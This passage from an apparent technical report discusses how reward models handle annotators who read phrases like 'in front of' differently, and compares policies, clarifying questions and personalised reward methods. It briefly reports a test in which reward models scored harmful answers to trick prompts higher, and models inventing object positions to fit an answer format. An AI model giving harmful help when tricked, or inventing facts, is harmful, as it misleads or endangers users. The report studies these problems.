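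The groups of annotators should otherwise be as similar as possible. Comparing Germans with Tongans would make it hard to separate the effect of spatial conventions from differences in taste, education and experience of the task. It would be better to recruit both groups from the United States, since more than a fifth of Americans surveyed prefer translation. Both groups should judge the same pairs under the same guidelines. The two base models should share a design and size and differ only in their pretraining text. Small models would make this affordable, and several training runs for each combination of base model and annotator group would show how much the results vary by chance.

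The number of spatial comparisons also matters, because a handful of training records involving "in front of" may be too few for the annotators' choices to change the base model's habit. The researcher could train further versions with no spatial comparisons, a few hundred and several thousand. If the version with none prefers the near side, that preference must come from the base model or from what the version learned on other prompts.

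Zhang and colleagues' results on cultural questions partly fit this design. An existing reward model scored 54.6% on CARB, and a version retrained on their data scored 75.5%. When they kept their data and method the same but started from a different 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 78.8% to 68.5%. Both the preference data and the base model therefore affected the score. However, the datasets differed in their prompts as well as their annotators, and the scores measure accuracy on cultural questions, not which of two legitimate readings a model chooses.

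None of the studies in this section trained reward models on comparisons from annotators with different spatial conventions while keeping the base model fixed, so they can't show how much of a reward model's preference for the near side comes from its annotators. A developer who has the base model and the preference data can get a partial answer fairly easily by removing every comparison that mentions a spatial relation, retraining the reward model and running the paired test again.

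## Deciding whose convention a reward model should follow

An audit can show that a reward model gives higher scores to the near side of the box than to the far side, but the developer must decide whether that is a fault. The answer depends partly on why some annotators chose the far side. They may have understood the instruction differently from the other annotators, or understood it the same way but wanted the robot to do something different.

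### Disagreements about meaning and about values

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. The best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing the squirrel's front, right side, back and left side, because the squirrel's front always points towards him. The first meaning uses an absolute frame of reference and the second an intrinsic one, and once people see this they have nothing left to argue about.

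The disagreement about the ball also disappears if the instruction says "on the side nearest us" instead of "in front of", because English and Hausa speakers will then agree on where the ball goes. But if a user asks a chatbot whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, annotators who agree on the meaning of every word may still prefer different answers, because some give more weight to family duty and others to the user's own life.

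When annotators differ over "in front of", there is usually a fact about what the user meant, because the user had one side in mind and would object to the other. There may be no such fact when they differ over the care home, and the developer has to decide how to treat people who disagree.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, errors and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences. Developers should fix the noise and record the signal. The ball example fits neither category well, since a Hausa speaker who picks the far side has made no mistake and expressed no belief about how to live. Ghafouri and colleagues say that personalisation may be appropriate when annotators' values differ. It also suits the ball example, where interpretations differ, because the ambiguous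 words are the user's own.

A vote among annotators is weak evidence of what one speaker meant. If 1,001 people vote on a factual question and each has an independent 56% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But when 1,001 Japanese speakers vote on the ball, each reports a personal habit, so a larger vote only measures the spread of habits more precisely. In the 2017 survey, 56% of those with a clear preference meant the far side, so the far side would almost certainly win the vote, yet the next Japanese user would still have a 44% chance of meaning the near side.

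"What the user meant" can refer to what the user wanted or to what their words mean in the community whose usage they intend to follow. Chalmers describes a version of the squirrel dispute in which both parties intend to use words as their community does, and one of them is mistaken about that usage. A Hausa speaker writing in English could be in this position, wanting the ball on the far side but also intending to use "in front of" as English speakers do. A vote among English speakers is good evidence of ordinary English usage but poor evidence of where this person wants the ball. A household robot should act on where the person wants the ball, while a court interpreting a contract might give more weight to ordinary usage.

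### Prompts that mix meaning and values

The ball example is unusual in involving only one kind of disagreement. Many text prompts combine both, as when a user asks whether prison guards tortured someone. Annotators might agree on everything the guards did and differ only over whether to call it torture. But calling an act torture also condemns it, and Chalmers notes that what a community counts as "torture" can greatly affect its attitude to an act. Defining the term would settle the verbal question, but people would still argue about which definition to adopt.

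Developers can partly separate disagreements about meaning from disagreements about values or tastes by asking annotators what they think the prompt means before asking which answer they prefer. If annotators who interpret the prompt the same way also choose the same answer, the disagreement was mostly about meaning. If they still choose differently, values or tastes are probably involved.

Some users also have no settled intention. *Felicitous Underspecification*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Jeffrey King, describes someone on a beach who watches distant surfers and says, "Those guys are good." The remark can be perfectly good even if nothing, including the speaker's intentions, determines exactly which surfers it covers. A user who only wants the ball out of a doorway may likewise say "in front of the box" without having a side in mind. Annotators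 then have no intended side to identify, but the robot can't choose the wrong one because either will do.

A harder case is a user who forms a preference only after seeing the options. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences, so an AI system can influence the signals its developers use to judge it. If a chatbot asks whether an email should be formal or friendly, the user may settle on one and never consider a short, blunt email. This seems a serious problem for questions of style and advice. It is less of a problem for the ball, since most people in the German and American samples kept to one reading from scene to scene without prompting.

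### Three roles for annotators

How much weight annotators' choices should carry also depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, which have different implications for who may overrule whom.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. Designers should select annotators who judge as the designers would, and can overrule anyone who doesn't. Coyne places InstructGPT in this model because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". If the designers use reflection, every far-side choice is an error, and they may correct it without asking what the annotator meant.

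In the evidence model, annotators give designers information they lack, which may be a plain fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, or a fact about what a community believes or prefers. In the ball example, annotators' answers are good evidence of how many people in their community mean each side by "in front". Designers can overrule annotators with better evidence, such as a larger survey or a correction from the user, but the designers' own habit of saying "in front" for the near side isn't better evidence. Designers should also record the percentage who chose each side, not just the most common answer. Coyne advises against using agreement between annotators as a quality check here, since annotators from a divided community should disagree.

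In the authority model, annotators decide and designers must comply even if they disagree. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have consented to it. A representative panel of a robot's users could make the near side the default, and the designers could not then reverse that decision just because they preferred the far side. The panel's authority covers the choice of default, including how to distribute the mistakes that any default will cause, but its decision does not change what a particular Hausa speaker meant.

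All three models describe the relationship between annotators and designers and leave out the person who gave the instruction, who normally knows best what it meant. Whatever role the annotators have, a user's correction, such as "no, the other side", should override the views of both annotators and designers, except where other people's safety depends on a shared meaning.

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing a model for each. A developer could treat annotators' choices about "in front of" as evidence, give a panel authority over the default, and let annotators extend the company's taste in how pictures look. Coyne thinks companies have a fairly strong claim to decide style, because the product is theirs.

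Mixing the models carelessly can defeat their purpose. If a team wants to learn how people speak but rejects annotators who disagree with its researchers, it will mostly learn how its researchers speak. Coyne also warns that a company could appear to pass responsibility to its annotators while keeping control of the result. For example, it might select people who are likely to choose the near side, then announce that "our annotators chose the near side".

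### Four policies for the ball

Even with good evidence about annotators, the developer needs a policy for deciding which answer should score highest. The table compares four policies, using the 2017 counts for German and Japanese speakers and leaving out people with no clear preference.

| Policy | What the reward model needs | Wrong side for German speakers | Wrong side for Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
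| The user's own convention | Evidence about this user | 0% if the evidence is right | 0% if the evidence is right |
| Majority convention of the prompt's language | The language of the prompt | 7% | 44% |
| One fixed default, the near side | Nothing extra | 7% | 56% |
| Asking | An answer that asks which side | 0% if the reply is clear | 0% if the reply is clear |

#### The user's own convention

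When the robot knows each user's own convention, following it gives the best results, because the majority's convention isn't imposed on anyone. An American who means the far side gets the ball on the far side. However, it is difficult to find out which convention each user follows.

Inferring the convention from a user's nationality may lead a model to stereotype them. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving language models a demographic profile of the person they were answering for raised average accuracy in five of seven models, by up to 0.27, but only by pushing individuals towards the typical answer of their group. In a preliminary experiment, adding survey-based statements of values as if they were the agent's memory raised GPT-5.1's rate of this homogenisation from 81.4% to 93.3%. Real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping.

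In the ball example, relying on a profile marked "Japanese" would put the ball on the far side for every Japanese user. This would make exactly the same mistakes as following the majority, even though it might look like personalisation.

Evidence about the individual is much more useful. Suppose people follow their usual reading nine times out of ten. After seeing where a Japanese-speaking user puts one ball, the robot would misjudge that user's convention about 10% of the time on average, instead of 44%.

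The robot should be careful about applying what it learns in one task to others. *Moving Forward in Space and Time* compares how people in Germany, the United States, China and Tonga describe where objects are with how they interpret an event being moved "forward" in time. The preferred frame almost always differed between the two tasks. Participants in China, for example, most often used translation for objects but an intrinsic frame for events. Similarly, a correction that a bilingual user gives in Hausa may not apply when they speak English. A robot that remembers corrections should therefore record the language and the task along with the side.

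#### The majority convention of the prompt's language

The prompt already reveals its language, so this policy needs no personal data. It also suits people who intend to speak as their community does.

But its mistakes always affect the same people. If 100 Japanese-speaking users each give ten instructions, the robot will make about 440 mistakes, all of them affecting the 44 people who mean the near side. Coyne calls the failure to consider a minority's preferences when ethics requires it "majoritarian collapse", and attributes it partly to designers treating minority answers as noise. Choosing sides at random, in proportion to the survey, would spread the mistakes across everyone. It would also raise the error rate from 44% to 49% and make the robot unpredictable, which seems worse even for the minority, because people can at least learn to work around a robot that is always wrong in the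 same way.

The majority can also be slim. Reflection is the most common reading of "in front of the box and to the right" among Farsi speakers, but 49% of those with a clear preference read it differently. Beller and Bender describe the variation they found as "a cultural rather than a purely linguistic phenomenon", which is a reason to doubt that language is the right category. For English, a developer would also have to decide whether to count people who write it as a second language.

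#### One fixed and declared default

A fixed default has the advantage that everyone can learn it. Suppose two people direct a crane that is lowering loads beside a container. If the crane adapts to whoever is speaking, neither can be sure where the load will go when the other says "in front of the container." If the phrase has one meaning that both know, each can check the other's instructions. Similarly, sailors use "port" and "starboard" because the words name the ship's own sides whichever way a sailor is facing.

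In safety-critical work, a workplace standard should override even a user's known habit, provided the employer has trained everyone to use it. It might be safer still to ban "in front of" and require "on the side nearest the operator".

A default works less well for the general public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to assume that users generally have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. That is sensible for most requests, but it doesn't settle which side of the box to use, because reasonable people mean different sides by "in front". The *Model Spec* also asks models to state their assumptions where appropriate, which helps more. By saying "I've taken 'in front' to mean the side nearest us", a model informs users of the default when they need to know it.

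Publishing the default elsewhere may not help much, because people with a settled convention often don't notice that another reading exists. It also means that only people whose habits differ from the default have to learn it. If a company chose the near side for the whole world, more than half of Japanese speakers with a clear preference would have to adapt, compared with one in 14 German speakers.

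#### Asking

Asking users what they mean works for minorities, bilingual users and people whose convention changes from task to task, without guessing which group they belong to. The question has to name the places, as in "the side nearest us or the far side?" Asking "Do you mean in front from your viewpoint?" would not help, because reflection and translation both start from the user's viewpoint but put "in front" on opposite sides.

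Questions take time, and asking too many can make them ineffective. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions may lead users to approve everything automatically. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person, where a question about one task uses attention that another might need more.

There is some evidence that models adjust to how much time the user has for questions. In an experiment in *LHAW*, the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the user as either a supervisor waiting to answer questions or an executive with less time to spare. The model completed 64.9% of checkpoints with the supervisor and 56% with the executive, but each question to the executive brought a larger gain (0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.09).

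A reward model may not encourage clarifying questions even when they would serve users better, because the Borda count can rank a question below an answer that follows one of the two conventions. Developers therefore need a separate rule for when a question should get the highest score.

### When a question is worth its cost

The robot should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best default is wrong, L is the cost of the mistake and c is the cost of the question. The left side is what the robot can expect to lose by acting without asking. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, call the general form of this quantity expected regret, the amount an agent stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information.

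Based on the 2017 counts, p is about 7% for German speakers and 44% for Japanese speakers. The table assumes a question takes the user five seconds.

| Time lost if the side is wrong | Expected loss, German speaker | Expected loss, Japanese speaker | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 4.4 seconds | Neither |
| 1 minute | 4.4 seconds | 27 seconds | Japanese speakers |
| 10 minutes | 44 seconds | 4 minutes 25 seconds | Both |

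Asking for clarification is worthwhile when a mistake wastes more than about 11 seconds for a Japanese speaker or 68 seconds for a German speaker. The German threshold is approximate because five of the 140 Germans had no clear preference. If the default is wrong for them half the time, the chance of a mistake rises to 9% and the threshold falls to 56 seconds.

People follow something like this rule, but not very closely. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to respond in various ways to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" When there were two cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking which cabinet rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. A third cabinet made no further difference, although it made a wrong guess more likely. The rating for asking also rose when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door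 with a sledgehammer, but the estimated effect was only about 4.5 points. The participants were rating imagined situations, and the researchers did not vary how burdensome asking was.

In another of their experiments, people could avoid the choice by giving a longer answer. A bartender who doesn't know whether a customer wants alcohol can list every drink, and participants tended to do this when the list was short and ask when it was long. A chatbot can often cover two readings in the same way, but the robot has to put the ball on one side of the box or the other.

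The basic rule assumes that the user's reply is correct. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses a version in which the reply is sometimes wrong. If the robot simply follows a reply that has a chance ε of being wrong, it should ask when (p − ε) × L is greater than c. With a 5% chance of a misleading reply and a one-minute mistake, asking a German speaker would save only about 1.4 seconds on average, which is less time than the question takes.

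Easy corrections also weaken the case for asking. If saying "no, the other side" and waiting for the robot to move the ball takes five seconds, a mistake takes no more of the user's time than a question. The robot should then act first, because every user has to answer a question but only some have to make a correction.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lists possible intentions, simulates how the user would reply to a question or correct an action, and asks only if asking has a higher net expected value than acting. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. A language model simulated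 the users, so real people might find the questions more or less annoying than the test assumed. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on longer reasoning to produce the right questions.

Asking a question saves more time if the robot remembers the answer. If one reply clarifies six similar instructions, each of which could cause a one-minute mistake, the expected saving for a German speaker rises from 4.4 to 27 seconds.

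Remembering users' answers also makes the rule fairer. Because the rule minimises the average time lost, it can neglect a small minority. If a mistake wastes a minute and the robot considers each instruction separately, a German speaker who means the far side gets the wrong side every time and is never asked which side they mean. Asking each new user once would largely prevent this and take about five seconds per person. The robot would then need the language's majority convention mainly for users who don't reply.

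## Correcting a reward model that enforces one convention

A developer may want a model to follow each user's convention, or to ask when the convention is unclear. A reward model that receives only a prompt and an answer can't support either policy, because it gives the answer "the near side" the same score for every user. The smallest fix is to give the reward model the missing information about the user's convention. Larger fixes change what the reward model outputs, fit it to individual people, or change how annotators judge clarifying questions. Most developers would need more than one of these fixes, because a reward model that can use a stated convention still needs a source for it.

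### Recording the missing context

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, by adding a note such as "By 'in front of', this user means the far side." During training, the note records the convention of the annotator who made the choice, and after training it records the user's. Rewriting every training prompt to name the side would also end the disagreement, but adding a note is better because users will go on writing "in front of".

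Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into identifying the context and then judging the answers given that context. They prove that the model's error in predicting the gap between two answers' scores is at most its error when given the right context plus the difference between the gaps it predicts under the guessed and right contexts.

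Suppose a user means the far side, and the correct gap between near and far is −2.5. Given the right note, the model produces −2.0, an error of 0.5. If it wrongly guesses that the user means the near side, it produces +2.0, which adds 4.0 to the error. Nearly all of the error in the second case comes from guessing the wrong convention, so a developer with a limited budget might do better to collect users' conventions than to collect more comparisons.

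The second step only helps if the model uses the note. To train models to do this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 records in which the context decides which answer is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer deals with nutrition and history, and is better when the context asks for nutritional facts. The other deals with economics, and is better when the context is about the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, and people agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small check.

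The table shows how often three models picked the right answer when the context was either a one-sentence criterion or a longer description of the user's situation.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on this kind of data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

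When the context was a general profile of the user, the trained model's accuracy was only 80.3%. "The user speaks Hausa" resembles such a profile, whereas a note on which side the user means is more like the criterion, so the developer should record the convention itself wherever possible.

The same design works for the ball. Each pair of pictures appears in two records. One has a note that the user means the nearest side, and the near picture is labeled as better. The other has the opposite note, and the far picture is labeled as better. A model that ignores the note can't get more than 50% accuracy on this data.

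There is a real risk that a reward model will ignore the note. Pitis and colleagues also told models that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. On one dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still preferred the ordinarily better answer 86.5% of the time. The specially trained model did so only 29.3% of the time on that dataset, but 51.8% of the time on real chatbot conversations, when the rate should have been well below half. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a later benchmark, found that descriptions of a user's values and style improved reward models' choices, but even the best setting remained more than 25% below the benchmark's ideal level.

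The other weakness is that someone has to know what to write in the note. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) raises this objection to reward models that take a list of criteria and weights, since the developer has to specify both in advance. A developer who has never noticed that "in front of" can mean the far side won't list that convention.

A developer who doesn't know the user's convention can average each response's scores under the different conventions, weighted by how common each convention is. Unlike the Borda count, this average can rank a clarifying question above both sides of the box. The scores must reflect how much people with each convention care about the result, which the developer can't always infer from comparisons.

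### Training on examples labelled with their frame

The context can also go into the answer. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (August 2026) trained vision-language models on answers that name their frame of reference. Each of the roughly 4,000 training examples has a picture, a question such as "Where is the plant?", and an answer that describes the object's position twice. The first description uses the observer's viewpoint, which they call egocentric. The second uses the reference object's own sides, which they call allocentric and linguists call intrinsic.

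GPT-4o drafted the first 500 answers, programs corrected the objects' positions and depths, and people fixed the remaining errors. The team then trained a model on these examples, had it write more, checked the new ones by hand, and repeated the process.

Without such training, models rarely mention a frame. When Chen and colleagues asked five models questions that named no frame, 94.6% to 100% of the answers didn't name one either. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL improved from 4.5 to 8.2 out of 10 on observer-based descriptions and from 2.7 to 6.3 on object-based ones. GPT-4o, which did the scoring, gave its own answers 7.3 and 5.9, even though it had detailed instructions when answering.

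The team also tested the model in a simulated robot that had to find objects from requests such as "find the plant right of the sofa". They ran ten trials in each of six scenes. On requests that named no frame, the model succeeded 78.3% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. On requests that said "from your perspective", it succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 70.0%.

The first of those gains is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues scored the ambiguous requests by the object's own left and right. When the sofa faced the robot, the untrained model never found the plant scored as correct and the trained model always did. But many English speakers would mean the plant on the right of the picture, and the trained robot would go to the wrong one. In this test, training replaced one unstated convention with another. It also reduced success from ten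 trials in ten to five when a wheelchair faced away from the robot, an easy case because both frames gave the same answer.

The plain box has no front, so Chen and colleagues' format allows only the observer's viewpoint for it. They also replace "in front of" with phrases like "between the observer and the box". Such phrases make the ball's position clear, but the robot can't learn from them where to put the ball when a user says "in front of". The format also leaves out compass directions, so it would not serve speakers of Kuuk Thaayorre.

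### Predicting a distribution of scores

When nobody has recorded annotators' conventions, a reward model can at least show that a prompt divides people. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a distribution of scores, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then

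P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A second version divides the range of possible scores into steps and outputs a probability for each. Training works as before, by making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The near side should get a wide distribution if some annotators value it highly and others don't want it at all. But comparisons between the near and far sides alone can't determine its width. In the even mix of German and Japanese annotators, a gap of 0.48 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 4.8 with a combined spread of 10 both predict that the near side wins 68.4% of the time. The model has to learn the scale from comparisons with other answers.

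Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

If there are only two answers, with the intended side worth 1 and the wrong side 0, r² equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of people who mean the near side. That gives 0.73 for the German annotators, 0.14 for the even mix and 0.01 for the Japanese annotators. A low value means that the answer alone is a poor predictor of how much a given person will like it.

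In a test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the measure fell when the two datasets were combined, as intended. The mean-and-spread version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, although it had no information about which standard applied. The stepped version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because a value of 0.53 came from mixed data in the first version and from harmlessness data alone in the second, an auditor should compare values only within one version.

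Developers can also use the distribution to avoid answers that some people would strongly dislike, by rewarding a low percentile instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The stepped version did so 32.1% of the time when answers were scored by the mean, but only 13.4% when they were scored by the first percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the standard model's.

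In the ball example, scoring by a low percentile could favour asking which side the user means. At the first percentile, both sides score low even among Germans, because 7% of them mean the far side. Nobody regards asking as the worst answer, so the robot would ask everyone. At the tenth percentile, it would put the ball on the near side for Germans and ask Japanese speakers. The percentile therefore sets how large a minority must be before the robot asks, assuming the model has learned the distributions accurately.

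The preference distributions that reward models learn are still fairly rough. Zhang and colleagues, who traced why annotators disagree, trained distributional models on every individual vote, using both the strength and direction of each preference. They used AUROC to measure how well the models detected disagreement. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best distributional model scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2 and 0.62 on MultiPref, compared with 0.49 and 0.46 for a Bradley–Terry model.

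Both gains are about 0.16. Accuracy in predicting choices does not fall on MultiPref and falls by only about two percentage points on HelpSteer2. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 still gets the order wrong about a third of the time. It is good enough for choosing which prompts people should look at first, but not for deciding by itself when a robot should ask.

A wide distribution also does not show why people disagree or which reading a particular user wants. A prompt about "the near side" has the same distribution whether the user is German or Hausa. If every annotator uses reflection, or majority voting has already removed the minority's choices, the distribution will be narrow and the prompt will look unambiguous.

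*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a few examples of someone's earlier choices as context and outputs a distribution over the probability that they will prefer one answer to another. If a user has twice put a cup on the far side of a jug, the distribution for the ball should shift towards the far side. The paper treats examples from other prompts as evidence of a shared criterion, not as repeated votes on the current pair, so the model has to learn how well a choice about a jug predicts a choice about a box.

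### Fitting a reward to each person

Training a separate reward model for each language group would still leave 44% of Japanese speakers with a clear preference on the wrong side. Training one for each person would need far too much data. Low-rank reward models are a compromise. They learn a small set of scoring functions from everyone's choices and give each person a weight for each function:

r(person, answer) = w₁ × φ₁(answer) + w₂ × φ₂(answer) + …

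Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the shared functions, and the w's are the person's weights. A new user only has to supply enough choices to estimate their weights.

Two functions would be enough for the relative frames. Let φ₁ reward the near side when the instruction contains "in front of", and let φ₂ reward the viewer's right when it contains "to the right of". A person who uses reflection has positive weights on both. Someone who uses translation has a negative weight on φ₁, and someone who uses rotation has a negative weight on φ₂. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) doesn't allow negative weights, so it would also need a function that rewards the far side.

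Bose and colleagues tested how well the method predicts the choices of people who were not in its training data. The table compares it with a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone. The PRISM and Reddit results come from real people, and the PersonalLLM results come from simulated users.

| Dataset | Comparisons from each new user | One model for everybody | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, chatbot answers | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
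| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit, summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

The number of comparisons needed depends partly on which ones the user sees. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose each comparison to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. For example, once a user has shown that "in front" means the near side, a comparison that tests left and right is more useful than another that tests "in front". Their method needs 10 to 20 answers to estimate a user's weights, although in tests with simulated users it outperformed a standard reward model after five. Real users preferred its personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

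These figures are encouraging for tastes that affect many prompts, such as length or formality. Spatial conventions are harder to learn because they rarely come up. If one comparison in 200 involves "in front of", only about one in 50 users will meet it in four comparisons. The other users' choices won't reveal their convention unless it correlates with some other taste. Rarity also affects the shared functions, which capture the differences that explain the most choices in the training data. A method with only a few functions may therefore never learn one for the near and far sides, and then no number of questions to the user would help.

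The developer can fix both problems by adding spatial comparisons to the training data and asking new users a few spatial questions. If people follow their usual reading nine times out of ten, the majority of three answers about the ball will match that reading 97% of the time. The training data must also include a code identifying each annotator, which many datasets leave out.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for reducing a person to a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. Shenfeld and colleagues do use uncertainty to choose questions, but they score answers with the single best estimate. The criticism matters for the robot because it should treat someone who has placed one ball differently from someone who has placed 20, even if its best guess is that both follow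 the same convention.

Reward models fitted to individuals can also be combined to represent a community. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that assembles a "jury" of these models, has each rank the candidate answers, and picks a winner by an explicit voting rule. In a small demonstration with simulated people from three centuries, models fitted to 20 comparisons per person ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly. Freedman chose the shared functions by hand, so the demonstration didn't test whether a system could learn suitable ones.

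The voting rule mattered more when the jury was diverse. Juries from a single century picked the same winner under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but the mixed jury did so in only one of three.

Changing the voting rule would not help with the ball. If everyone ranks asking second, instant-runoff voting eliminates it first because it has no first-choice votes. Asking also loses head to head to the near side in the even mix. The jury is still useful because anyone can inspect its votes and see that 32% went to the far side. The developer can then use the individual user's reward model for that user's own ball and keep the jury for defaults that everyone has to share.

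Freedman's system also allows for change over time. The developer keeps the shared functions, periodically fits weights for new people and drops the oldest jurors. That could help in a place like Tenejapa, where schooling in Spanish may be changing how younger people talk about space.

### Rewarding questions and stated assumptions

A robot that doesn't know the user's convention can ask. Ordinary preference data discourage this because annotators judge a question before anyone has answered it. An annotator who means the near side will naturally prefer a finished picture with the ball in the right place to an unanswered question.

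Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, have annotators judge a response after the conversation continues. If the model asks a question, the annotator replies, sees the model's final answer, and then decides whether it is what they wanted. Each candidate's score is the share of annotators who end up satisfied. In the even mix of Germans and Japanese speakers, the near side scores 68%, the far side 32%, and a clear question 100%. Asking therefore wins under this scoring, although it can never win the ordinary Borda count in this example.

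They tested the idea on factual questions, many of which had several possible answers. Simulated users replied to the models' clarifying questions. The table gives F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the final answers matched the ones users expected.

| Base model | Never asks | Always asks, ordinary reward model | Always asks, judged after the reply | Chooses whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
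| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 |

Judging after the reply improved F1 by about 4 to 6 points over an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single answers. Part of the benefit of asking may come from hints in the simulated user's replies. The simulated user knew the expected answer, and the researchers removed replies that contained it but could not rule out less direct hints. Asking helped even on unambiguous questions, which is consistent with such hints. They are less of a problem in the ball example, because the reply should reveal which side the user means.

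The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random.

The scoring rule also barely penalizes asking a question. A direct answer wins ties, but asking wins whenever it satisfies even slightly more people. The robot would therefore ask every German speaker about the ball, since asking would satisfy 100% of them rather than 93%. A developer can correct this by subtracting a penalty from a question's score, so that asking wins only when it saves users more time than it takes.

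When mistakes are easy to undo, the robot can instead act and state its assumption, as in "I've put the ball on the side nearest us." Annotators judging this answer need to see the user's correction as well as the first placement, or they will mark it down as a plain mistake.

Rewarding a fixed form of words, however, risks producing false descriptions. Chen and colleagues' models, when trained on fewer than 2,000 examples, filled in the required format with an invented position even when the object was not in the picture. This stopped with more training data. A reward for naming the frame should therefore also depend on whether the description is true.

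Better training won't be enough if developers keep choosing models with tests that penalise clarifying questions. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that model judges score such questions lower than answers that cover several readings. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. On six underspecified prompts, one of the models had asked the user for clarification, and the response that asked lost in five of the six. This is a small sample, but it is consistent with the lower scores.

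In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) make such tests fairer by adding invented follow-up questions and answers to an underspecified question. For "Is coffee good for you?", the additions might include whether the user has high blood pressure. Evaluators then judge the responses for that user. With this information, agreement among human evaluators rose by about 3 to 9 points, although only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Agreement among model judges rose by 3 to 11 points, and every increase was significant.

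Context could also change which model won. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the evaluators had the context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. When only the evaluators had it, people still preferred Gemini, so the reversal seems to come mainly from GPT-4o using the context better. Model judges reversed their preference even when the models they were judging didn't have the context.

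Malaviya and colleagues used the same method to test which users default answers suit. GPT-4o's answers without context seemed to fit Western users and people with middle or high incomes best. This finding is tentative because a model made the ratings, and their correlation with people's ratings was only 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income.

To apply this test to the ball example, the evaluator would judge each answer twice, once for a user who means the near side and once for a user who means the far side. Placing the ball on the near side without comment would pass only for the first user, while asking which side the user means would pass for both but take an extra turn.

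### Checking that the repair worked

A repaired reward model should change its preference when the stated convention changes. The auditor scores the same two pictures twice, once with a note that the user means the nearest side and once with a note that the user means the farthest. The model passes only if it prefers the correct picture both times. This test is stricter than counting single answers, because a model that always prefers the near side gets half of the single answers correct but passes none of the pairs. A model that gets 98.5% of single answers correct must pass at least 97% of pairs, while one that gets 90% correct might pass only 80%.

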